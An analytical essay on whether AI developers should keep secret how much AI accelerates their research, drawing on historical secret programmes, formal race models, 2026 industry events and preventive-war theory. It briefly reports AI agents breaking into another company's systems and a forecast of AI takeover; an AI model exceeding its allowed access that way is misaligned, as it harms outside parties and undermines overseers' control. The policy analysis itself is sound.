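
Suppose governments started ten secret programmes 40 years ago. Six became public after an average of eight years, and four remain hidden. Historians who studied only the six would conclude that such secrets last eight years on average. The true average is at least (6 × 8 + 4 × 40) ÷ 10 = 20.8 years, and that minimum will rise while the other four stay hidden.

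Some of these secrets came out only by luck or by choice. If Pasechnik had not defected, Western governments might have gone on underestimating the Soviet programme for years. Historians would credit public-key cryptography entirely to the Americans if GCHQ had never released its papers. Even the known cases are incompletely understood. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their 900-page history of the programme, could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

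Famous cases also make secrecy seem more important than it is. Historians write about bombs and missiles because these weapons had large effects. A government may have hidden dozens of minor advances for decades without gaining or losing anything, and few people would bother to study them.

### How a research speedup differs from a weapon

The owners of a weapon usually know whether it works, but even AI developers struggle to measure how much AI speeds up their research. Truman could have learned the essential facts about the bomb from one honest briefing, but a regulator who read everything Anthropic knew in 2026 would still have been unsure how much of its progress to credit to AI. A satellite photograph couldn't settle the matter either, because it can show how large a data centre is but not whether the chips inside are serving customers or running experiments for an AI researcher.

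A company that wants to earn money from its speedup also has to sell the resulting models, and each release reveals some of its progress. GCHQ had no customers, so it could keep its discovery secret. An AI developer's staff can leave for a competitor, which Manhattan Project scientists could not do during the war. A developer can delay revealing its progress by keeping its best models in-house, but then it gives up the revenue from selling them.

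No treaty forbids a developer from speeding up its research. Soviet officials had to hide their biological weapons to avoid admitting a crime, and they kept lying after others had discovered the weapons. A developer with a large speedup has no such crime to hide, so it may have less to lose by telling the truth when someone asks. If governments agreed to limit the pace of AI research, a developer that exceeded the limit would have the same reason to lie as the Soviet officials did.

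The biggest difference may be how long a secret has to last to be useful. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb eight years after its spies first reported on the Western projects. DeepSeek previewed a rival to OpenAI's o1 after 69 days. A six-month secret would have mattered little in the history of the atomic bomb, but it could hide a great deal of AI progress.

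## What formal models say about information in a technology race

In a mathematical model of a technology race, researchers can change what the competitors know and keep everything else the same, which historians can't do with a real race such as the one for the atomic bomb. Several such models exist, and their results differ on whether competitors behave more safely when they can see each other's progress.

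### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

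A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e, called enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities run from 0 to a maximum µ, which determines how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if µ is 2 and very little if µ is 20.

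In an example with two teams, where e = 1 and µ = 2, each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it given what the other does.

If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But the cut also adds a risk of d in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

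e × s/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e)

With these numbers s = 1, and there is no risk at all.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks, because they rarely win and so rarely suffer the consequences of a dangerous design. A team with capability c does best to choose safety level s = c/(1 + e), which here is c/2. The stronger of the two teams wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

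If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them, Δ, matters. When the leader chooses safety s, the other team can match the leader's score only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the other team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore deter the other team by keeping s at or below Δ/e. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

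Particular pairs of teams show why the last two cases differ:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 80% | 80% |

A strong team that learns its rival is far behind can take every precaution and still win, but one that learns its rival is close behind gives up most of its precautions. The second effect is larger here, and it matters more as µ, the importance of skill, rises. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When they also know each other's, the winner is reckless whenever the teams are close, which happens more often. If µ rises to 4, the risk falls to about 8% when teams know only their own capability, but only to 23% when they know both.

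Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the more teams know, the greater the danger, but they acknowledge that their formulas only partly support this. With enmity e = 0.5 and maximum capability µ = 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everything. When teams know everything, a lead of 0.5 is enough to make the leader completely safe. A team that knows only its own capability would need a capability of 1.5 to be completely safe, which is above the maximum.

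The model is always safest when teams do not know their own capability. Taken literally, this means a developer should not measure its speedup, even in private. But teams in the model know exactly how much safety their precautions provide, while a real developer measures its progress partly to find out which precautions it needs. Total ignorance was also more realistic in 2013, when, as Armstrong and colleagues noted, teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. For developers in 2026, it is more useful to compare the case where each team knows only its own capability with the case where every team's capability is public.

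### When luck matters

The better score always wins in that model, so a hair's breadth can decide everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the rules but added luck. Two states compete, and a state's lead is its score minus its rival's:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. When m is 0, a lead makes no difference and each state has a 50% chance. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m approaches infinity, the model becomes the earlier one.

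Luck makes cutting corners less worthwhile, even for two states that know their capabilities are exactly equal. A small cut in safety, d, raises such a state's chance of winning by d × m/4, and winning is again worth e × s. Balancing this gain against the added risk of d/2 gives a safety level of s = 2/(m × e), capped at 1. With enmity of e = 0.9, both states choose complete safety at m = 2, 0.44 at m = 5 and 0.22 at m = 10. In the model without luck, they would choose 0.

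Public knowledge therefore does less harm to close rivals when luck matters, and it still stops developers with no hope of catching up from gambling. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. They expect decisiveness to be low early on and in new fields, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high in the final stages or when a technology improves on an existing one. On this view, developers should reveal their capabilities early and keep them private near the end.

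Emery-Xu and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. They let the loser's safety count for up to half of total safety, since the loser may run dangerous tests too. The overall risk rose because each state then benefited less from its own precautions. Greater enmity also made states less careful, regardless of what they knew.

Their historical examples are less persuasive than the mathematics. They cite the missile gap as a case of hidden capabilities, but the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead only partly explains the American buildup. They use the space race as a case of visible capabilities and a small gap. Sputnik showed the Americans how close the contest was, and they launched their own satellite four months later. That fits the prediction about speed, but a failed satellite launch could not cause the kind of shared disaster in the model.

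Both models also fix in advance what the competitors know, so no competitor can choose to publish, spy or lie. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

### Do followers give up or try harder?

Economists modeled research races, mostly to explain competition for patents, long before anyone applied such models to AI. These models describe how hard rivals work rather than how safely, but a rival that works harder because of what it sees its competitors doing is racing in much the same sense.

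In the simplest models, a tiny head start can end the contest. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that a follower should drop out if the leader can be sure of staying ahead to the finish, but competes vigorously if it has some chance of jumping ahead. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added chance to the research and found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race. Competitors would therefore race harder if they could see that the gap was small than if they could see that it was large.

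Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, questioned the first half of this. When Celera challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project was ahead but still moved its target date two years earlier. Celera kept going despite being behind, and finished a draft first. Doraszelski attributed the mismatch with earlier models to their common assumption that work already done within a stage has no effect on a firm's chances. If knowledge accumulates, a leader can ease off and rely on what it has learned, while the follower has to work harder to catch up.

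This result may not hold early in the race if knowledge has increasing returns, meaning that three times as much of it is more than three times as useful. The follower may then work less than the leader. Knowledge may have increasing returns for a developer whose AI helps to build better AI. Doraszelski also found that a firm responds to a rival's progress by working harder if it already knows a lot, and by easing off if it doesn't. The same announcement of progress could therefore lead the second-placed developer to work harder and the tenth to ease off.

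Laboratory experiments give the theory mixed support. *Racing with uncertainty*, an experiment that shares its title with the Harris and Vickers paper it tests, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and that the size of the gap mostly did not have the predicted effect. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that players tried hardest when tied, as the theory predicts.

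*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people in a more recent experiment, where pairs of players acted as rival companies and chose between safe and unsafe development. In each round, safe development advanced a player one step and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also gave a higher immediate payoff but raised the chance that a winner would lose everything. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, and players became more likely to choose it after their rival had.

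The second finding is firmer, because the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for both patterns after their preregistered predictions had failed. Every player could see the rival's progress, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have made anyone more careful.

### Revealing results to make a rival quit

A leader has a reason to show followers how far ahead it is if it expects this to make them give up. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a firm that has finished the first half of a project before its rival. Publishing the interim result proves that the firm means to continue, which may persuade the rival to quit, but it also gives the rival something to build on.

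Suppose two firms each get an interim result between 0 and 1, and a firm's finished product is worth, on average, the midpoint between its interim result and 1. Finishing costs 0.6. If both firms finish, competition leaves each with 80% of its product's value. A rival with an interim result of 0.3 expects a product worth 0.65, so it would finish if it thought the leader had quit. If it knows the leader is continuing, it expects only 0.52, which is less than the cost of finishing, so it drops out.

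Now suppose that publishing a result helps the rival close half the distance to it. If the leader publishes a result of 0.6, the rival improves to 0.45 and expects 0.58, so it still drops out. If the leader publishes a result of 0.9, the rival improves to 0.6, expects 0.64 and stays in. So the leader may publish a good result but hide an excellent one.

The leader gains nothing by publishing if its rival already assumes the leader will continue. Gill found that, for this reason, the leader does not publish when competition is strong and costs are moderate. The published version of the paper, Gill (2008), adds that when development is cheap, the leader can deter its rival just as well without disclosing anything.

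A speedup figure gives rivals little help, so by this reasoning even a very fast developer could publish one safely. But nobody doubts that the frontier developers intend to stay in the race, so the figure would discourage a rival only if it showed a lead too large to overcome. Detailed evidence would show this more convincingly but would also help the rival more.

### Openness that changes the gap

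Sharing methods can make competitors more equal, which is a different effect from showing them how far apart they are. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers this equalizing effect. If every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come mainly from computing power and data, and more developers end up near the front.

Bostrom, a philosopher who helped develop the 2013 model, thought the leader in a tight race could neither pause for safety work nor accept a safe system that ran much more slowly than a dangerous one. If a safety mechanism needs six months of work after the rest of the system is ready, a developer with an eight-month lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead can't.

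The same closeness has a political benefit because it makes a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI. Bostrom also distinguished between kinds of openness. He favoured openness about safety techniques and goals, worried most about sharing source code and scientific methods, and said only that openness about capabilities might "possibly" tighten the race too. A speedup figure is information about capabilities, so his argument is least definite about the effect of publishing one.

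### What changes when the leader is pulling away

| Source | Effect of information or openness | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Public knowledge is the most dangerous if enmity is high and skill matters | The best score always wins |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Public knowledge is safer than private until the race becomes decisive | Luck can beat a better score |
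| Harris and Vickers | A large visible lead reduces effort, a small one raises it | Past work within a stage doesn't help |
| Doraszelski | Followers eventually work harder than leaders | Knowledge accumulates |
| Gill | Leaders reveal good results and may hide the best | Publication proves commitment but helps rivals |
| Bostrom | Shared methods tighten the race | Sharing makes developers more equal |

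The two safety models fix capabilities at the start, but a speedup changes the gap between developers over time. Suppose developer A is ahead of B by one year of progress at the old pace. If A has a speedup of 2 and B has none, the gap after another year is two years. If A has a speedup of 2 and B has a speedup of 3, B catches up in that year. In the 2013 model, A could be more careful if B learned of the first situation, and would be less careful if A itself learned of the second. If a speedup were published without showing who is ahead, readers could take it to mean that the leader is pulling away or that a rival is catching up.

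Growth that feeds on itself probably also makes a race more decisive, because a small lead can grow into a large one. Public knowledge would then be most dangerous while the gap is still small and everyone expects it to widen. Once the gap is wide, the same knowledge could help, because laggards could see that cutting corners is useless. Publishing a speedup might also change how decisive rivals think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues think states that expect fast progress probably believe small advantages matter more, and warn that unfounded hype could therefore raise the risk.

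A wide gap makes a race safer only if the loser can accept defeat. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in related work, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high. If the leader's AI might give it lasting power over everyone else, the laggard has good reason to be very hostile and may deploy a dangerous system while still behind.

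Secrecy can widen the gap between laboratories. In a simulation in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), small differences between laboratories compounded when they kept their gains to themselves. Laboratories that shared more of their gains moved fastest from general AI to superintelligence, in about 2.8 years. If that is right, secrecy gives the leader more room to be careful, while sharing keeps rivals closer together but leaves everyone less time before superintelligence.

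*The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return for other discoveries from the leader. When the prize for winning is large, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two. A leader that hides its speedup makes the pact harder to negotiate, because the laggard can't tell how far behind it will soon be or what its restraint is worth.

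## Does openness make AI developers race harder?

Formal models disagree about whether competitors take more risks when they can see each other's progress. People who follow the AI companies disagree too, mostly because they believe different things about how those companies behave. Anyone who wants developers to hide a speedup for the sake of safety has to accept four premises:

1. Rivals will learn of the speedup only if the developer tells them.
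2. They are not already working as fast as they can.
3. The news will make them go faster.
4. Going faster will make them less careful.

The argument holds only if all four are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance that all four are true would be about 24%.

Kokotajlo once accepted this argument because he feared that the winner of an open race would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power. By the time he wrote *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he thought the race was happening anyway and that only an international agreement could slow it much, though he said he was not confident about this.

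### Would rivals find out anyway?

Companies keep new capabilities to themselves for a while. In 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that a frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it, and he expected companies with very strong AI to wait longer. A critic argued in a comment on the essay that even if China's government learns of new capabilities through spying, American competitors may not, because they probably don't spy on each other the way the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project.

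But American companies have other ways to find out. Researchers change jobs and talk to friends, and another commenter thought that investors and people in the industry "basically know what is happening". When METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Mowshowitz found this consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying, so the report probably didn't surprise their competitors. A sudden jump would be easier to hide. If a company's speedup rose from 2 to 5 within a month, its rivals might not hear about it for some time.

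### Are rivals already going flat out?

Kokotajlo expected rivals to race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless". Some insiders describe the industry that way. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said the company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Yet both companies slowed down that year, so they evidently had some choice about their pace. OpenAI paused part of its model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Anthropic postponed a large training run in November. A company with that choice might decide against slowing down if it learned of a competitor's speedup.

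Even a company that goes as fast as its budget allows could go faster with a bigger budget. The critic argued that disclosure would help rivals justify and secure very large investments. Suppose disclosure let a rival double its computing power for experiments. If people's work and computing power count equally in the Cobb–Douglas formula, the rival's research on methods would go √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. This would matter less for the leading developers, which already had enormous budgets by 2026.

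### Would the news speed them up?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic sets an example on safety and its competitors feel pressure to follow. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is ahead, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers even the best current safety practices too weak to make up for the race to superintelligence.

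However, competitors can see who is ahead from the models each company sells. If they are losing customers to Claude, they have reason to hurry whether or not Anthropic publishes how much AI speeds up its research.

The critic also objected to much more than publishing a figure. Kokotajlo's proposals included giving outsiders access to internal models and letting employees discuss safety in public without approval. The critic thought these measures would point rivals towards the right research and let them train their own models on the internal models' answers. The critic suggested that the disagreement might be about how much the measures would speed rivals up, but nobody in the exchange estimated this.

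The critic suggested that openness might even slow research, because companies would have less reason to fund discoveries they couldn't keep to themselves, but was wary of relying on such indirect reasoning.

### Does going faster cost safety?

Safety work takes time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reports.

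A lead can give a developer some of that time. Anthropic postponed its training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead, and it could put a company with a one-month lead behind.

But a company with a lead doesn't have to use it for safety. One reply to the critic said the main question was whether American companies would spend more on safety if their American competitors were further behind, and whether this would outweigh the benefits of informing more people. The critic agreed that transparency would probably increase spending on safety, but saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would reduce it because of concerns about public relations, lawsuits and the economy.

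The effect of openness also depends on who learns from whom. If a careful company learns of a reckless one's discoveries, it catches up, which is good for safety. But a company that spends more on safety probably also spends more on guarding its secrets, so a rule that made everyone share could hurt the careful company more.

The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when a developer has made a sudden advance and disclosure would help others repeat it, and weakest when the developer would only be disclosing a figure that roughly confirms what competitors already believe.

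### The argument for openness

Supporters of openness say that secrecy makes rivals assume the worst, prevents developers from agreeing to slow down, and keeps the public from demanding a slowdown.

Rivals sometimes assume the worst about each other, as American analysts did during the missile gap, but they can also guess too low. A published speedup of 2 should calm a company that thought its competitor's speedup was 3 and alarm one that thought it was 1.2. Mowshowitz writes that METR's report on Anthropic led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. So in the best-documented case, disclosure seems to have alarmed outsiders more than it reassured them, although competitors may have guessed more accurately than outsiders did.

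The claim about agreements is better supported. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers get 3 points each if both go slowly and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3.

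Now suppose they agree to go slowly, and a developer that cheats has a chance p of being caught early enough for the other to speed up too. It can then expect

4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p

If p is more than one third, this is less than 3, the reward for keeping the agreement. Imperfect checks can therefore work, provided they reveal a speedup while the other developer still has time to respond.

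However, developers could check on each other without publishing anything. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. These evaluators could confirm that a company was keeping its promise without revealing how much AI speeds up its research. So the need for checks is a good reason to show evaluators the evidence, but not necessarily to publish it.

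Even with full openness, developers would face other obstacles to slowing down. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the US government to waive competition law so that companies can coordinate. Governments also worry about their rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

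A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argued that the public can dismiss talk of rapid progress as hype until a credible source confirms it. An evaluator's report would help confirm it, but people who believe the report may not ask for a slowdown. According to Axios, OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. A government that learned a foreign company's research had doubled in speed might pay its own companies to catch up.

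### Making a speedup less valuable to its owner

Two proposals go further than publishing a figure and would require developers to share so much that a company would gain little advantage from speeding up its own research.

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together and require "total research transparency". Anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code, designs and experimental results, and could run the same experiments. Model weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers, and customers' data would stay private. If one country objected to something it saw, the two would discuss it and perhaps ban it.

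Under these rules, competitors would learn of a company's discovery immediately, so the company would gain no lead from it and would have less reason to rush. Outsiders could also see for themselves whether a company was breaking a rule.

Cotra likes this part of the plan because of the difficulties METR has had. Evaluators now have to explain in advance how each piece of information they want to publish bears on risk. When METR prepared its pilot study of AI agents inside companies, it could not ask open-ended questions, such as how a company trained its models, that might have revealed problems nobody had thought of. For months, only a few of its staff could discuss everything the companies had shared. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

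But Cotra says total transparency would be very hard to achieve. Companies would lose very valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects the world to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. The plan could also make things worse if the agreement collapsed, because everyone would by then have the same methods and the race would restart with the competitors closer together than before.

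A more modest proposal, "internal model transparency", would require a developer to offer any model it uses internally to researchers at competing developers, but would let it keep its methods secret. Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best data for training a scientific model. Without the rule, the coding model speeds up only Anthropic's research, so Anthropic might overtake Google DeepMind in science too. The rule would allow Google DeepMind to combine the coding model with its own better data and stay ahead.

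In a made-up example, a better research agent costs 10 to build, earns 6 from customers, and is worth another 30 if it gives its owner a lead over competitors. A company that can keep the agent to itself gains 26 by building it. If it has to share the agent, it loses the lead and ends up 4 worse off, so it would rather wait for someone else to build one. But if customers would pay 15, the company gains 5 even when it has to share. Coding models bring in a lot of money, so a rule requiring companies to share their agents would weaken the incentive to automate research but not remove it.

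Inspectors' work would be fairly simple, because they would only need to check that competitors could use the same models as a company's own staff. Somebody would still have to decide which companies the rule covered, and stop them from offering a weakened version or charging absurd prices. One drawback, which the proposal's author admits, is that it would probably speed up AI progress overall in the short term, because companies that had fallen behind could use the leaders' models to compete again. A slowdown is also harder to negotiate among many companies than among a few. If only American companies had to share, Chinese ones could keep automating their research in private.

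### What developers did in 2026

In an open letter published on 28 July called *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories came mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and included Amodei. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's post *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 signed anonymously.

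Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement, published the month before, pointed to the same need. That supports the idea that openness about a speedup can lead to calls for restraint. But OpenAI had revealed the Hugging Face break-in only a week before the letter appeared, and that may have frightened people more than any figure on the speedup.

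In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and he called on the industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Constantin reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

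When a leading developer announced that its research was accelerating, its main competitors responded by publicly supporting a slowdown. Such statements are easy to make, and companies could make them while privately speeding up. New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states.

No competitor publicly said that METR's November report had changed its plans. The best-known responses came from outside the companies. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. The competitors' silence is weak evidence that they did nothing, because a company can move computing power to automated research without telling anyone.

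### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company had also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

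Forecasters soon estimated how much delay these measures would cause. The AI Futures Project published its estimates in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model of AI progress, so their results are not independent of Lifland's.

| Measure | Lifland's estimated delay | Gould and Bostock's estimated delay to superintelligence |
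|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 126 days |

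The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic kept doing research. When training starts in January, the company can use any better methods it has found in the meantime. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial", but he was comparing it with the gaps between competing companies. A company can lose much of its lead through a delay that barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

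Competitors didn't visibly take advantage of the delay. On the day of the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes and put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer delay, and five days is too short to see whether a competitor has changed its training plans.

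Outsiders also couldn't tell how much Anthropic had given up. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had reached a natural gap between training runs and was using its chips for later stages of training. Another thought an employee would expose a fake delay. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them see its original schedule and publish what they found. Steven Adler had made a similar point about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions.

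### What would count as a test

None of these events shows whether disclosure makes rivals race harder, because each came with new models, security incidents or calls for restraint. A good test would need a disclosure that surprised competitors when little else was happening, and records of what they had planned beforehand.

Embedded evaluators could collect such records at several companies, noting when each company planned to start its next training run, how long it meant to test the model before using it internally, and how much computing power it had set aside for safety work and automated research. Each company could then measure its speedup every quarter and choose at random whether to publish the figure immediately or six months later. If competitors tended to bring training forward or cut their testing after a surprisingly high figure was published, but not while a similar figure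 was still secret, that would support the case for secrecy. If they kept to their plans, or accepted limits they had previously refused, that would support openness.

Because there are only a handful of developers, the test could detect only large effects. If testing normally takes six weeks, give or take a week, evaluators would notice a cut to two weeks but not a cut to five. They would also have to compare figures published alone with figures published alongside detailed evidence, since a competitor might ignore a bare figure but learn a lot from one with evidence. Companies could start keeping the records now, before anyone has a speedup large enough to be worth hiding from the evaluators.

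## Could a hidden speedup lead states into war by mistake?

A company that worries about a competitor's speedup can hire more researchers or train its next model sooner. A government could also hack or bomb a foreign rival's data centres to stop the rival from becoming stronger later, which political scientists call a preventive strike. If the rival hides its progress, the government has to act on a guess, which may be wrong.

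### Why states fight when both would lose

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the puzzle of why states fight when war is costly and both should do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly the division that a war would produce. Suppose two states are arguing over $100, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war that would cost each side $20. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gave each more than $30.

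Leaders may miss such a deal because they have information that their opponents lack and reasons to misrepresent it. If both sides are sure of winning, each thinks war is worth $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know. But a weak state gets better terms if it looks strong, and a strong state may hide its strength so that its opponent doesn't prepare. Leaders know this, so they give little weight to mere statements. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

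Japan's war with Russia in 1904 shows how hard it can be to correct an opponent's mistake. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan's chances were about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better spies and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would not have believed a boast about the army, and explaining the war plan could have ruined it. A government whose developers had a large secret speedup would have a similar problem. Rivals could dismiss a claim made without proof, and detailed proof might help them catch up or show them what to sabotage.

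Fearon's other explanation for war is that a state that is growing stronger can't commit to being moderate later. Suppose states A and B divide $100 every year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. B has an even chance of winning a war this year. But A's AI research is accelerating, and from next year B's chance will be 10%.

- If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = $480.
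- If B waits, A can give it at most $100 this year. A war next year would be worth only 0.1 × 900 − 20 = $70 to B, so A will offer it about that much for the remaining nine years. B ends up with about $170.

So B attacks. Both states would have preferred to split the money evenly every year, which would have given them $500 each, but nobody could have held A to that. Fearon points out that a state in B's position attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not necessarily because it fears being attacked.

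Neither side in this example is mistaken about anything, so openness would not have prevented the war, and might have caused it by warning B while B could still fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's explanations to the period before a state develops superintelligence, and treats states' inability to make binding promises as the greater danger.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes what a government in B's position might fear. If the United States were the only country with AI that outperformed people at most mental work, it might be able to impose its wishes on other countries indefinitely, and perhaps even threaten their survival. Nobody knows whether AI could give a country that much power, but foreign leaders might be tempted to start a preventive conflict just because they thought it could.

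### What secrecy adds

A state can't easily hide or halt its economic growth, but it chooses whether to start a weapons programme. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that this difference affects whether rivals go to war. If rivals are certain to detect a programme, the threat of preventive war deters the state from starting one, and peace holds. If the programme might go unnoticed, the state is tempted to finish it before rivals find out. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because they suspected it of having secret weapons programmes. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

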